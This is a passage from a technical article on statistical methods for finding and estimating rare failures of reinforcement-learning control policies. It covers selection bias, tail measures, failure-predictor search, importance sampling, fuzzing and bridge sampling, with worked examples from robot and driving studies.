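Suppose 50 policies each fail once in 1,000 episodes on average, and a tester runs each one for 1,000 episodes. About 32 of them will fail at least once, so the rule selects them. The other 18 won't fail during the test, although all 50 are equally unreliable. If the tester reran all 50 on fresh episodes, about 12 of the 32 selected policies would show no failure, and about 12 of the 18 discarded ones would fail at least once.

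The 32 selected policies also look less reliable than they are. Because the rule excludes policies with no failures, the selected ones average about 1.6 failures each, which suggests a failure rate of 0.16% instead of the true 0.1%. There is a 62% chance that at least one of the 50 policies fails four or more times, which would make its estimated failure rate at least four times its true value.

The threshold on the mean has the opposite effect on policies that fail more often. A policy with a true failure rate of 1.5% passes only if it fails ten times or fewer, which has a 12% chance of happening. Its failure rate in the selection episodes is then at most 1%.

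A single failure in 1,000 episodes leaves the true failure rate very uncertain. The 95% interval runs from roughly 0.003% to 0.56%, a factor of about 200. The interval is also misleading if the rule selected the policy because it failed. A policy with a true failure rate of 0.002% will fail at least once in about 2% of 1,000-episode tests. Whenever it does, the tester selects it and calculates an interval that lies entirely above the true rate.

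Confirmation episodes don't have this problem, and they also narrow the intervals. After 100 selection episodes, the 95% intervals for the collision rates of the delivery robot policies P2 and P3 were 0.03% to 5.4% and 0.6% to 8.5%, which overlap for most of their length. After 1,000 confirmation episodes, they were 0.1% to 1.0% and 1.9% to 4.0%. These don't overlap, so the tester could now say that P3 was less reliable.

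Measuring a failure rate precisely takes far more episodes than catching one failure. *How many to sample?*, a statistical guide to monitoring animal welfare, gives figures that also apply here. If the true rate is 1%, it takes 13,891 samples to bring the upper 95% limit down to 1.15% on average, and 29,799 to bring it down to 1.1%. Catching at least one failure with 95% probability at that rate takes only 299. Someone who only wants failures to examine can stop long before the estimated failure rate is precise, but shouldn't then use that estimate to rank the selected policies.

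### The same luck in the mean

Choosing policies by their mean also favours those that scored well by luck. Zhang and colleagues show how large the effect can be. They trained several methods on household tasks, with three runs for most methods, and tested about 20 checkpoints per run for 100 episodes each. They then compared the success rate of each run's best checkpoint with the average of its last five checkpoints, a set they had chosen in advance.

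The two measures disagree about which method is better at moving a plate between two racks:

| Method | Best checkpoint | Average of last five |
|---|---|---|
| ACT | 70.0% | 60.1% |
| Diffusion Policy | 67.3% | 61.7% |

(Both methods learn by imitating human demonstrations instead of from rewards, but the statistics are the same.)

Luck alone could produce gaps of about this size. When the true success rate is 60%, the standard error over 100 episodes is 4.9 percentage points. The highest of 20 independent measurements is on average 1.87 standard errors, or about 9 points, above the true rate. The gaps in the table are 9.9 points for ACT and just under 6 for Diffusion Policy. Luck probably contributed less than 9 points, because the checkpoints of one run resemble each other and were all tested on the same seeds, so their errors aren't independent.

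In other cases the policies did get worse. DEAS, a reinforcement learning method that learns from a fixed set of demonstrations, reached 97.0% on closing the dishwasher at its best checkpoints but only 27.2% over the last five, which Zhang and colleagues attribute to a real decline late in training. Nearly every checkpoint could close a drawer, so luck could not raise the best scores much, and the gaps on that task were 0.2 points or less. Over nine tasks the average gap ranged from 5.5 points for Diffusion Policy to 13.6 for DEAS.

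Under the joint rule, a policy whose mean only just reached m will therefore probably average less in the confirmation episodes. The effect is stronger if the tester uses the same episodes to pick each run's best checkpoint and then to apply the thresholds. Applying m again to the confirmation mean removes policies that passed by luck.

### Other measures of the lower tail

Several other measures of the lower tail depend less on a single episode. The simplest is a low quantile, such as the 1% quantile, which is the return that 1% of episodes fall at or below. With 1,000 episodes, it is the tenth-lowest return.

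Another measure is the average of the worst few percent, which comes from finance and is known as conditional value at risk or expected shortfall. *Measuring the Reliability of Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* defines it as E[X | X ≤ q], where X is the return and q is the chosen quantile, and applies it to repeated runs of a fixed policy. For costs, where higher is worse, the average covers the upper tail instead. The safety cost of 204 that Tetteh and Fleming found in the worst 10% of episodes is such an average.

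The third is the score that Flageat and colleagues propose for choosing policies, mean − α × spread, which they call the lower confidence bound. The name comes from a method for optimising functions that take a lot of time or computation to evaluate. Unlike the bounds that GS and colleagues calculate, this score has no stated probability of being right.

We can compare these measures on four example policies with 1,000 episodes each. Policy A always returns 950. Policy B returns 960 except in ten failed episodes, which return −40. Policy C returns 960 except in one failed episode, which returns −40. Policy D never fails, but returns 910 in half its episodes and 990 in the other half. The last two rows use α = 1.

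| Measure | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 950 | 950 | 959 | 950 |
| Minimum | 950 | −40 | −40 | 910 |
| 1% quantile | 950 | −40 | 960 | 910 |
| 5% quantile | 950 | 960 | 960 | 910 |
| Average of worst 1% | 950 | −40 | 860 | 910 |
| Average of worst 5% | 950 | 760 | 940 | 910 |
| Mean − median absolute deviation | 950 | 950 | 959 | 910 |
| Mean − standard deviation | 950 | 850 | 927 | 910 |

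B and C have the same minimum, although B failed ten times as often. The 5% quantile doesn't reveal either policy's failures. The 1% quantile reveals B's but not C's, and if B had failed nine times instead of ten, its 1% quantile would have been 960 instead of −40. If B's true failure rate is 1%, it fails ten or more times in only 54% of tests of this length.

The average of the worst 5% changes more smoothly. It separates all four policies and, unlike the minimum, settles towards a fixed value as n grows. It ranks B last, which is sensible if the aim is to measure how bad the bad episodes are overall. But it averages C's single failure with 49 normal episodes, so C scores 940, better than D's 910, even though D never failed.

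The average of the worst few percent also needs enough episodes. In the simulated-robot experiments in *Measuring the Reliability of Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*, each policy had 30 runs of 1,000 steps. The worst 10% is then only three runs, and a failure that occurs in one run in 100 has a 26% chance of appearing at all. Thirty runs are therefore too few to show much about rare failures, but they can reveal common weaknesses. The finished policies of SAC and TD3, the two algorithms with the best median performance, ranked relatively poorly on both the spread of returns and the lower tail.

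Flageat and colleagues' score does worst on this data. With the median absolute deviation as the measure of spread, it ranks D last and gives B the same 950 as A. If a policy's normal episodes all earn the same return, this spread stays at zero until at least half the episodes fail. Flageat and colleagues open their paper with the example of a robot that cooks a superb breakfast 85% of the time and burns the eggs otherwise. If all the superb breakfasts earned the same return, the spread would be zero for this robot too.

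The score does measure consistency between ordinary episodes. In a walking task with random starting positions, policies trained with SAC averaged about 7,270 with a median absolute deviation of 1.7. Policies trained with evolution strategies, which improve a policy by trying random changes to its parameters, averaged about 5,310 with a deviation of 0.3. The evolved policies scored higher than the SAC policies once α was as high as 2,000.

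Flageat and colleagues also tried the standard deviation and the interquartile range (the distance between the 25th and 75th percentiles) and found similar trends among their algorithms. But the choice matters a lot for the four policies here. The interquartile range is zero for both B and C, so it also doesn't reflect their failures. The standard deviation is affected by rare failures, and it ranks B last and C between A and D.

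### When to use the minimum

The minimum is still the best of these measures for finding rare failures to study. The selection is meant to find policies like Policy C, and only the minimum shows the full size of its failure. The minimum also comes from a particular episode, which the tester can replay. A quantile or an average of the worst few percent is less useful when failures are rarer than that percentage, because most of the episodes it covers are then successes.

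The minimum indicates only that at least one episode went very badly. The failure rate with its interval and the probability of a return below a fixed threshold are better guides to which policy is more reliable.

The minimum can also hide other failures. If a policy crashes once with a return of −60 and gets stuck 20 times with a return of 140, its minimum reflects only the crash. After selecting a policy, the tester should therefore review all its failed episodes, not just the worst.

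## Finding failures too rare for random episodes

In random testing, most episodes start from conditions that the policy handles easily. In a failure search, the tester draws many possible start conditions, guesses which are dangerous, and runs the policy only from those. This is worthwhile because drawing a start condition takes almost no time or effort, while running an episode takes simulator time or, on a physical machine, someone to supervise it.

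### Learning from weaker versions of the policy

A model that predicts failure from the start condition would provide the guess, but training one takes many examples of failure, and a good policy rarely produces any. Uesato and colleagues got round this by using older versions of the same policy. These failed much more often, and the training log already contained their failures, so the team needed no new episodes. The method has three steps:

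1. For each logged episode, take the start condition, whether the episode failed, how far training had got, and how much random exploration the agent was using. Leave out early training, when the agent failed very often. The team kept the last 150,000 episodes for a driving agent and the last 200,000 for a humanoid.
2. Train a neural network on these records to estimate r(x), the probability that the policy fails from start condition x.
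3. Draw a large batch of start conditions from the test distribution, and run the policy from the one with the highest r(x). Repeat with a new batch until an episode fails.

Drawing new batches keeps the tester from getting stuck on one bad prediction, since r is only an estimate. If r were perfect, it would be fastest to find the most dangerous start condition and run it repeatedly. The batches held 1,000 start conditions for driving and 10,000 for the humanoid. Making them ten times smaller typically raised the number of episodes needed more than fourfold, while making them ten times larger cut it roughly in half.

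The predicted probabilities can be inaccurate as long as they rank the start conditions correctly. Suppose the chance of failure is the danger of the start condition multiplied by the general weakness of the policy. Weak policies fail often, so we can soon learn from their data which start conditions are dangerous. The predictor may misjudge how weak the final policy is, but that changes every prediction by the same factor, so the ranking stays the same.

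### How many episodes the predictor saves

Uesato and colleagues tested five agents on each of two tasks. In the first, a simulated car drives on randomly generated tracks and fails if it hits a wall. In the second, a simulated humanoid starts in a random standing pose and fails if its head drops below 0.7 metres. The table gives the expected number of episodes until the first failure, as the median of the five agents with the range in brackets.

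| | Driving | Standing humanoid |
|---|---|---|
| Random testing | 1,000 (200–2,700) | 110,000 (60,000–180,000) |
| Search with the predictor | 5 (3–11) | 33 (19–56) |
| Reduction | 198 times (65–250) | 3,100 times (2,100–3,800) |

The savings in time are smaller because the predictor takes time to train. For driving, the search took 1.1 minutes instead of 2.7 hours, but training the predictor took another 5 minutes, which reduces the overall speedup to 27 times. For the humanoid, the search took 6 minutes instead of 77 hours, and training took 70 minutes, for an overall speedup of 61 times. A tester who wants many failures has to train the predictor only once.

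The team also tried rerunning the start conditions that had caused failures in training, most recent first. On the humanoid task, this took a median of 10,000 episodes to find a failure, 11 times fewer than random testing, and required no model. But one of the five humanoids no longer failed from any of its old start conditions, so the team had to go back to random testing for it. The method didn't help with driving. Those agents had trained on sharper bends than the test used, so fewer than 20 of their training tracks could have occurred in the test, and none of these caused a failure.

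### Estimating the failure rate from chosen episodes

The humanoid's failure rate is about 0.001%, far below the 3% that a failure after 33 chosen episodes might suggest. To estimate the rate from chosen episodes, the tester has to correct for having chosen them. Importance sampling does this by weighting each episode.

Let d(x) be the probability density of start condition x in the test distribution, and q(x) its density among the episodes the tester runs. The weight is w(x) = d(x)/q(x), so a start condition that the tester runs ten times too often counts for a tenth. The estimated failure rate over n episodes is

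P̂ = (1/n) × [w(x₁)c₁ + … + w(xₙ)cₙ],

where c is 1 if the episode failed and 0 if it didn't. This estimate is unbiased: over many repeated tests it averages out to the true failure rate. That holds for any q that gives every start condition that can cause a failure some chance of being in the test.

The choice of q does affect how much the estimate varies from test to test. Its variance depends on the average of w²c, which is the integral of d(x)²r(x)/q(x) when r is accurate. Uesato and colleagues prove that the variance is smallest when

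q(x) = d(x)√r(x) / E[√r(X)],

where E[√r(X)] is the average of √r over the test distribution. To sample from q, the tester draws x from the test distribution, keeps it with probability √r(x), and runs an episode only if x is kept.

Suppose a delivery robot has a glass door on its route in 1% of start conditions. The predictor estimates a collision risk of 9% when there is a glass door and one in a million when there isn't.

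| | Glass door | No glass door |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the test distribution | 1% | 99% |
| Predicted risk, r | 0.09 | 0.000001 |
| √r | 0.3 | 0.001 |
| Share × √r | 0.003 | 0.00099 |
| Share of the episodes run | 75.2% | 24.8% |
| Weight | 0.0133 | 3.99 |

If the predictions are right, the true collision rate is 0.09%. Out of 1,000 chosen episodes, about 752 have a glass door, and about 68 of those end in a collision. The estimate is 68 × 0.0133 / 1,000, or 0.09%. In 1,000 random episodes, the tester would expect 0.9 collisions and have a 41% chance of seeing none. Random testing would need about 60 times as many episodes to give an equally precise estimate.

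Uesato and colleagues counted how many episodes it took to estimate the true failure rate to within a factor of three 95% of the time. Importance sampling needed 750 episodes for driving and 15,000 for the humanoid, while random testing needed 11,000 and 510,000. These reductions, about 15-fold and 34-fold, are far smaller than those for finding a single failure. An estimate of the failure rate has to account for every kind of failure, whereas a search can succeed by finding just one.

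### Comparing 50 checkpoints

Uesato and colleagues also used the weighted estimates to compare 50 checkpoints of a humanoid, spaced evenly over training after the weak early period. Random testing couldn't identify the best ones even after 500,000 episodes, or 10,000 per checkpoint if divided equally. By the end of the evaluation, 36 of the 50 had never failed, so it couldn't rank them.

To measure the true failure rates, the team ran each checkpoint for 160,000 random episodes, which took 231 CPU-days in total. Only two of the 50 checkpoints completed these without a failure, so at least 34 of the 36 with clean records in the shorter test had a fault that it missed. The joint rule would have discarded all 36.

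The team used the weighted estimates to look for the most reliable checkpoint, and the one they chose failed less than a third as often as the one chosen by random testing. Someone looking for policies that fail rarely can instead use the same estimates to find checkpoints with a high mean return and a small failure rate that is clearly above zero. Reliability rose and fell during training, so the last checkpoint isn't a safe choice for either purpose.

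### When weak and strong policies fail differently

The predictor is only useful if the final policy fails from roughly the same start conditions as its older versions. The reruns by Xu and colleagues can be used to check this because they show how the final policy did from start conditions in the training log. The percentages below are calculated from their counts for three tasks: parking, keeping a humanoid upright, and steering a simulated car along a track from camera images.

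| Task | Failures in the log that still fail | Successes in the log that now fail |
|---|---|---|
| Parking | about 40% | 0.5% |
| Humanoid | about 40% | 4% |
| Track driving | about 60% | 6% |

Past failures therefore help predict where the final policy will fail. On the humanoid and track-driving tasks, the final policy was about ten times more likely to fail from a start condition that had caused a failure before than from one that hadn't. On the parking task, it was more than 80 times more likely.

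But old failures don't cover everything, since more than half of the final humanoid's failures came from start conditions it had previously handled. Some of these changes are probably due to chance, because the team reran each start condition only once. These policies fail in 1% to 13% of episodes, and the link with older versions' failures could be weaker for a policy that fails once in 110,000 episodes.

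In *Rare event failure test case generation in Learning-Enabled-Controllers*, Vardhan and Sztipanovits (2022) independently tested the predictor on a simulated car that has to brake for an obstacle 100 metres ahead. They found that its quality varied a lot with the training process. Policies sometimes got worse during training, and failures from before such a change were poor predictors of the final policy's failures. Smaller training steps helped only a little.

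Even so, the predictor took an average of 36 episodes to find a failure on a road with a patch of different friction, compared with 22,252 for random testing.

Vardhan and Sztipanovits also fitted a probability distribution to the known failures and drew new start conditions from it. Engineers can update the distribution after each new failure and add dangerous cases by hand. In one series of ten searches, this method needed an average of 6 episodes to find each failure, compared with 24 for the predictor. Sampling close to known failures finds similar ones quickly, but it is probably a poor way to discover new kinds.

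A wrong prediction does more damage when the tester is estimating a failure rate. Suppose the delivery robot actually collides in one of every 1,000 episodes without a glass door, instead of one in a million. The true collision rate is then 0.19%. Only about 248 of the 1,000 chosen episodes have no glass door, and there is a 78% chance that none of these ends in a collision. If none does, the estimate stays near 0.09%, about half the true rate. If one does, its weight of 3.99 raises the estimate to about 0.49%. The estimate is still unbiased, but a tester who runs only one test will most likely get too low a number.

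Uesato and colleagues suggest running random testing alongside the search. If the random episodes include several failures, the tester uses the failure rate from those episodes. Otherwise, the tester uses the weighted estimate. This takes at most twice as many episodes as random testing alone. Bridge sampling, which approaches failures through a series of intermediate levels, works without older checkpoints but requires a measure of how close each episode came to failing.

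### Searching for mazes that defeat an agent

Another way to avoid relying on older versions is to search directly for failures in the finished policy. Ruderman and colleagues did this with agents that navigate computer-generated mazes from a first-person view. They optimised the maze structure to find the layouts in which the agents did worst.

The agents failed on simple mazes that a person listing difficult ones would probably have left out, so a tester who tries only the hardest-looking cases could miss such failures.

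The failures carried over to other agents, which supports the idea that separately trained policies can share weaknesses. The cause may be something the agents have in common, such as the mazes they trained on, rather than a quirk of one policy. Several policies selected from the same pool may therefore all have the same fault.

Like the unsafe inputs that Corsi and colleagues found by verification, an optimised maze doesn't come with a failure rate.

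### Evolving start conditions

A genetic algorithm searches by imitating natural selection. It keeps a population of candidates, scores them, and produces new ones by combining and altering those with the best scores. Scoring every candidate in the simulator would take a lot of computation, so testers often use a surrogate, a model that predicts the outcome with less computation.

Montero González (2025), in *Surrogate Reloaded*, applied this to a simulated car that has to reach a particular parking bay. The start condition consists of 24 numbers. Twenty of them specify which bays are occupied, and the others give the target bay and the car's position and heading. The car fails if it hits something or runs out of time. The search works like this:

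1. Train the surrogate on the later half of 8,790 logged training episodes. Only about 2% of these are failures, so the training data includes extra copies of them, some slightly altered.
2. Assemble a population of start conditions, using some that caused failures in training.
3. Score each one by the surrogate's predicted probability of failure.
4. Combine high-scoring candidates, for example by taking the parked cars from one and the starting position from another. Make small random changes, such as turning the car a few degrees.
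5. Repeat the scoring and breeding for several generations, then run the policy in the simulator from the resulting start condition.

Montero González compared two surrogates, each over 50 runs of 50 simulator episodes. Runs with an ordinary neural network found an average of 15.0 failures. Runs with a Bayesian neural network, in which each weight is a probability distribution instead of a single number, found an average of 19.1, and these failures were more varied.

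That Bayesian network was the best of ten versions in a preliminary comparison, and eight of them found fewer than 15 failures. The surrogate's settings therefore mattered at least as much as its type.

The thesis doesn't include random testing, but at a failure rate of 2%, 50 random episodes would contain about one failure. The search therefore has a large advantage, though perhaps a smaller one than it appears, because it starts from known failures and some of the 15 or 19 it finds may be repeats.

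On the track-driving task, one of Xu and colleagues' genetic searches produced an average of 36.8 failures in 50 episodes, but 33.0 of them were exact copies of failures in the training log. The researchers therefore counted only new failures when comparing methods.

They also built a surrogate called a world model, which predicts an episode step by step. It learns from every observation and action in the log, while an ordinary surrogate uses only start conditions and outcomes. For each candidate, the world model generates several predicted episodes. At each step, it estimates the chance that the episode ends there and the chance that such an ending is a failure. The candidate's score combines these two chances over all steps.

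### Does search beat random testing?

When only a few episodes can be run, a fair comparison gives each method the same number. Xu and colleagues allowed 50 per method. The best searches using their world model found an average of 14.5 new failures in parking, 21.5 for the humanoid and 12.2 in track driving. The best searches using other surrogates found 11.2, 17.6 and 6.8 respectively, although the difference for the humanoid could be due to chance. Random testing found fewer than one in parking and in track driving, and at most four for the humanoid.

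In *A Search-Based Testing Approach for Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Zolfagharian, Abdellatif and colleagues (2022) also found significantly more failures than random testing with the same number of episodes. Their genetic algorithm evolves whole sequences of states and actions, not only start conditions. They searched for unsafe states rather than low returns because unsafe behavior can earn a high return, as when a car ignores stop signs and arrives early.

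When episodes take little compute, giving each method the same amount of time makes more sense. *Evaluating Fuzz Testing for Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Kang, You and colleagues, 2026) ran random testing and five fuzzing methods for 12 hours each. Fuzzing means generating large numbers of unusual inputs to make a program fail. The study counted a crash only if a second, more reliable policy succeeded from the same start condition.

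Random testing came second on two of the three tasks. In Mountain Car it found 5,731 distinct crashes, 2% fewer than the best method, MDPFuzz. On a two-legged walking task it found 8,026, while MDPFuzz found 11,945. Random testing did well because it spends no time selecting the next episode. On the walking task it completed 444,764 episodes, while one of the slower methods completed 7,413 and found 97 crashes.

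The third task uses CARLA, a detailed simulator of city driving, where each episode takes much longer. MDPFuzz came first with 291 crashes, although its results varied widely between repeats, and random testing came fourth with 157.

These policies failed in 1.1%, 1.6% and 7.2% of random episodes, so their failures weren't especially rare. Lin and colleagues also tested policies that fail only 0.06% to 0.23% of the time. The table shows the number of episodes each method took to find a first failure, averaged over 20 attempts.

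| Method | Cart Pole | Lunar Lander | Mountain Car | Humanoid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random testing | 492 | 533 | 2,177 | 1,261 |
| MDPFuzz | 2,341 | 616 | 96 | 1,268 |
| CureFuzz | 2,183 | 614 | 1,502 | 1,117 |
| Quality diversity | 1,617 | 567 | 656 | 1,789 |
| Hard starts first | 63 | 70 | 444 | 525 |

MDPFuzz alters start conditions, using the reward and the states the policy visits to guide its search. CureFuzz favours unfamiliar situations, and quality diversity looks for failures with different kinds of behaviour. All three were slower than random testing on Cart Pole and Lunar Lander. Lin and colleagues point out that every successful Cart Pole episode has the same return, so the reward cannot guide a search.

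MDPFuzz was much faster than random testing in Mountain Car, but it and CureFuzz had 2,000 successful episodes to learn from beforehand. The average of 96 episodes can't include these, and adding them brings the total to about 2,100, close to the total for random testing.

The last row is Lin and colleagues' method. The tester first states which values of each variable make the task hardest, such as a high initial speed for Lunar Lander. The method then chooses start conditions far from those already tested, beginning with the hard values. This cut the number of episodes by 58% to 87% compared with random testing. The method requires no training or reward signal, but the tester has to know what makes the task hard. This isn't always obvious, as the simple mazes found by Ruderman and colleagues show.

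A sensible approach is therefore to start with random testing and add a search if failures are too rare or episodes take too many resources to run. Uesato and colleagues achieved the largest savings, with the rarest failures and a predictor trained on many failures of the same agent's older versions. Fuzzing methods guided mainly by reward or novelty have a much weaker record against random testing.

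For someone studying failures, their variety matters as well as their number. In CARLA, MDPFuzz's crashes fell into two groups of similar behaviour, while random testing's fell into about six. Kang and colleagues also found that different methods' crashes rarely started from the same initial conditions. Using two methods may therefore reveal more kinds of failure than running one for twice as long.

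### What search changes for the selection rule

A minimum return found by search can't be compared with one from random episodes. A search typically makes the humanoid fall within 33 episodes. A policy that falls in 1% of random episodes, about 1,100 times as often as the humanoid, has a 72% chance of completing 33 random episodes without falling. If the tester recorded both results as "minimum over 33 episodes", the far more reliable humanoid would usually look worse. The same problem affects the returns that Cyranka, Church and Lessard found by searching for persistently poor pendulum episodes.

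Minimum rewards found by search are hard to compare across policies, even when the tester uses the same method and number of episodes for each. A failure predictor may work well for one training run and badly for another, so a lower minimum may only mean that the tester had a better predictor for that policy.

A thorough search also makes the low minimum reward requirement too easy to meet, because nearly every policy may have some start condition that makes it fail. The tester can instead require a failure rate within a chosen range, estimated from random episodes or with importance weights.

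The mean return should come from random episodes alone. If half of 100 searched episodes made Policy B fail, its mean over those episodes would be 460 instead of 950, and the rule would discard it for failures that are rare in ordinary use.

A thousand fresh random episodes will almost never include a failure that occurs once in 110,000. To confirm such a failure, the tester should rerun the start condition that the search found, with new random seeds, and count how often the policy fails from there. Random episodes are still useful for checking the mean reward.

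The upper limit of 3/n on the failure rate doesn't apply when a search finds no failures, because that formula assumes random episodes. The policy may be sound, or the search may have missed its failures.

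## Policies with equal averages and different failure rates

If two policies have the same average reward, estimating each one's failure rate can show which is more reliable and which is more worth studying. *Neural Bridge Sampling for Evaluating Safety-Critical Autonomous Systems* (Sinha, O'Kelly and colleagues, 2020) makes this comparison for two agents that drive a simulated racing car, as a test of bridge sampling.

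### Two racing agents

For each episode, the simulator builds a new track from 12 checkpoints around a centre. Each checkpoint has a random angle within its own twelfth of the circle and a random distance from the centre, so 24 numbers define a track. The agent earns a total of 1,000 points for driving over every tile of the track. It loses 0.1 points per step and 100 points for going off the track.

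Both agents steer from images. The attention agent selects a few patches of each image to steer by. The world-model agent compresses the image, predicts what will happen next and steers with a simple linear rule. Sinha and colleagues counted a return of 150 or less as a failure. A car that leaves the track for good a quarter of the way round scores just below that.

| | Attention agent | World-model agent |
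|---|---|---|
| Mean return | 903 | 899 |
| Standard deviation of returns | 49 | 46 |
| Failure rate | about 1 in 40,000 | about 1 in 105,000 |
| Distinct kinds of failure | 2 | 1 |

The attention agent failed about 2.6 times as often as the world-model agent, although its average was slightly higher. The averages and failure rates come from 2 million random episodes. If each agent drove that many, the attention agent failed about 50 times and the world-model agent about 19 times, a difference too large to be due to chance.

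A failure lowers the attention agent's reward for that episode by about 750 points, so one failure in 40,000 episodes lowers its mean reward by only 0.02 points and hardly affects the standard deviation.

By convention, an agent has solved this task if it averages at least 900 over 100 episodes, but this standard could favour the less reliable agent. Given the means and standard deviations in the table, the attention agent would pass about 73% of such tests and the world-model agent about 41%.

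Sinha and colleagues also plotted each agent's probability of getting a return at or below each threshold. The two curves were clearly different. With the same number of episodes as bridge sampling (91,000 for the attention agent and 101,000 for the world-model agent), random testing couldn't tell the agents apart at thresholds below 160. At a threshold of 150, it would find about two failures of one agent and one of the other.

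The team compared the kinds of failure by using a looser threshold of 225 and looking for the main ways the failing tracks varied. These involved large differences in distance or angle between neighbouring checkpoints. The attention agent's failures fell into two groups, while the world-model agent's formed one. The attention agent would therefore be the better one to study, since it fails more often and in more ways.

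### From ordinary tracks to failures

Multilevel splitting is a simpler method that illustrates the idea behind bridge sampling. It uses a series of falling thresholds. Suppose 30% of random tracks give a return below 880, 30% of those give a return below 850, and so on down to a ninth threshold of 150. The failure rate is then 0.3⁹, or about one in 50,000. Random testing would need about 150,000 episodes for a 95% chance of seeing one failure, but 1,000 episodes at each level are enough to measure a share of 30% fairly well.

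Bridge sampling replaces the sharp thresholds with gradual weights. Let G(x) be the agent's return on track x. At level k, the weight of a track is

wₖ(x) = exp(−βₖ × max(G(x) − 150, 0)).

A track on which the agent fails always has weight 1. Other tracks have less weight the higher the return, and the penalty grows with βₖ. At the start β is 0, so every track has weight 1 and the sample consists of ordinary tracks. The method then works like this:

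1. Draw 1,000 random tracks and run the agent on each.
2. Raise β until the average weight of these tracks, relative to the previous level, has fallen to 0.3.
3. Draw a new set of 1,000 tracks from the current ones in proportion to their relative weights. Low-return tracks now appear several times, and many high-return tracks drop out.
4. Alter each track in eight small steps, running the agent after each one. Accept or reject the changes by a rule that keeps the sample in line with the weights. This turns the copies into different tracks.
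5. Estimate how much the total weight has shrunk since the previous level. Repeat from step 2 until a large enough share of the tracks make the agent fail.

Let Zₖ be the average of wₖ over all ordinary tracks, so Z₀ = 1. The estimated failure rate is

(Z₁/Z₀) × (Z₂/Z₁) × … × (Z_K/Z_{K−1}) × (share of tracks at the last level that fail).

The product of the ratios is Z_K. Multiplying Z_K by the last share gives the failure rate, because failing tracks kept their full weight throughout. This required nine levels for the attention agent and ten for the world-model agent.

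The average from step 2 already gives a rough value for each ratio. Bridge sampling improves on it by using the tracks from both levels:

Zₖ/Zₖ₋₁ ≈ (average of √(wₖ/wₖ₋₁) over tracks from level k−1) / (average of √(wₖ₋₁/wₖ) over tracks from level k).

This works well only if the two levels share many tracks. Sinha and colleagues therefore trained a neural network called a normalizing flow, which reshapes the sample at each level into a standard bell-shaped distribution. The reshaped samples overlap more, and the team could correct for the reshaping exactly.

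### How much the ladder saves

The table shows the variance of the estimated failure rate divided by the square of the true rate. Each method used the same number of episodes, and the team repeated each estimate ten times.

| Method | Attention agent | World-model agent |
|---|---|---|
| Random testing | 1.09 | 0.95 |
| Multilevel splitting | 1.02 | 0.82 |
| Bridge sampling without the neural network | 0.90 | 0.78 |
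| Bridge sampling with the neural network | 0.23 | 0.12 |

Random testing would need roughly five to eight times as many episodes to match the full method. Nearly all of this gain came from the neural network. Uesato and colleagues got a larger gain from importance sampling with a failure predictor, though they used different tasks and a different measure of precision.

The estimates are also rough, since a variance of 0.23 means they are typically off by almost half the true rate. If the errors are roughly normal, a single estimate for each agent would rank the two in the wrong order about one time in ten. A tester should repeat the whole procedure before relying on a difference of this size.

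Even so, running fewer episodes matters when a racing episode takes up to a minute to simulate. On one processor, 2 million episodes could take nearly four years, compared with about two months for 91,000.

Methods that approach failures in stages can also do worse than random testing. Sinha and colleagues tested a Mountain Car controller that other researchers had formally verified to earn more than 90 points from a range of starting positions, provided the car starts at rest. When they gave the car a tiny random starting speed, the controller fell short of 90 in about 1 in 60,000 episodes. These failures formed a thin, irregular region of start conditions that multilevel splitting and bridge sampling without the neural network struggled to explore, and both gave less precise estimates than random testing. Only the full method, bridge sampling with the neural network, gave more precise ones.

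*Enhanced Importance Sampling through Latent Space Exploration in Normalizing Flows* (2025) uses normalizing flows differently, searching for failures in the latent space itself, where they can be easier to cover. It reports better estimates on simulated racing and on a system that keeps aircraft from hitting the ground.

### Policies one update apart

The racing agents have different designs and training methods, so their different failures aren't very surprising. Rahn and colleagues found large differences even between policies trained with the same algorithm. Their 600 policies were trained with TD3, SAC or PPO, and all controlled simulated robots.

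The team made 1,000 slightly different variants of each policy by applying one training update to the same saved parameters, with a different batch of training data for each variant. They ran each variant once for up to 1,000 steps from a fixed starting state. The simulator and the policies were deterministic, so only the changed parameters could make the returns differ.

Their failure threshold of half the most common return gives the left-tail probability, which measures how often an update ruined a policy:

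LTP = P(0 ≤ Y < ½ × mode(Y)),

where Y is the return after one random update and mode(Y) is its most common value. If the most common return is 4,000 and 30 of the 1,000 variants return less than 2,000, the left-tail probability is 3%. Rahn and colleagues compared returns with the mode because the mean can fall between the successes and the failures and describe neither.

Policies with similar means had very different standard deviations and left-tail probabilities. In one example, SAC produced two policies with similar returns for a one-legged hopping robot. One hopped with a curved posture and was sometimes faster, but it often failed after an update. The other stayed upright and was sometimes slower, but almost all its variants did about equally well.

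A low left-tail probability doesn't by itself show that a policy is good. A policy that always does badly can have a left-tail probability of zero because its return has little room to fall. As with the joint rule, the tail probability is informative only when considered together with the average.

The team also trained new policies to imitate existing ones. For a two-legged walker, the correlation between copies and originals was 0.97 for mean return but only 0.22 for left-tail probability, the chance of a very low return. Imitation therefore reproduced the originals' average performance but largely not their failure rates. On a running task, both correlations were above 0.97, so the result depends on the task.

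### How the failing runs went wrong

Rahn and colleagues found the sudden missteps mentioned earlier by comparing pairs of runs. For each task, they randomly chose ten TD3 policies with a left-tail probability above zero. From the variants of each policy, they took one successful run, whose return was within 10% of the mean, and one failing run, whose return was below half the mode.

In nearly all the pairs, the failing run scored about as well as the successful one until the misstep, after which some robots began to lose points.

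The failing variants were therefore not worse walkers or runners in general. Images of one pair on the walking task show almost the same gait until just before the fall. In a failed episode, the moments before the reward drops deserve close study, because the average reward up to that point may not indicate that a failure is coming.

### Changing the situation or the policy

Sinha and colleagues' racing study tested each fixed policy on different tracks, while Rahn and colleagues changed the policy's parameters and kept the situation the same. Selecting a policy by running it for many episodes keeps the policy fixed, as the racing study did, so only that study's result applies directly.

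The joint rule would usually miss the racing agents' rare failures. With f = 150 and 1,000 episodes, the attention agent has a 2.5% chance of failing at least once and the world-model agent a 1% chance, so the rule would almost always discard both. If it selected one, that would be weak evidence of which fails more often. A higher f would catch more poor episodes, but the agent with more returns below 500 isn't necessarily the one with more returns below 150.

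Two agents are a small sample, but Tetteh and Fleming found a similar pattern with fixed policies in newly generated layouts. On one navigation task, policies from the FOCOPS and PPO-Lagrangian algorithms had mean safety costs of 52 and 55, but the worst 10% of their episodes averaged 134 and 229. These figures are averages over three training runs for FOCOPS and four for PPO-Lagrangian. The PPO-Lagrangian policies earned much less reward, so the two were similar only in mean cost.

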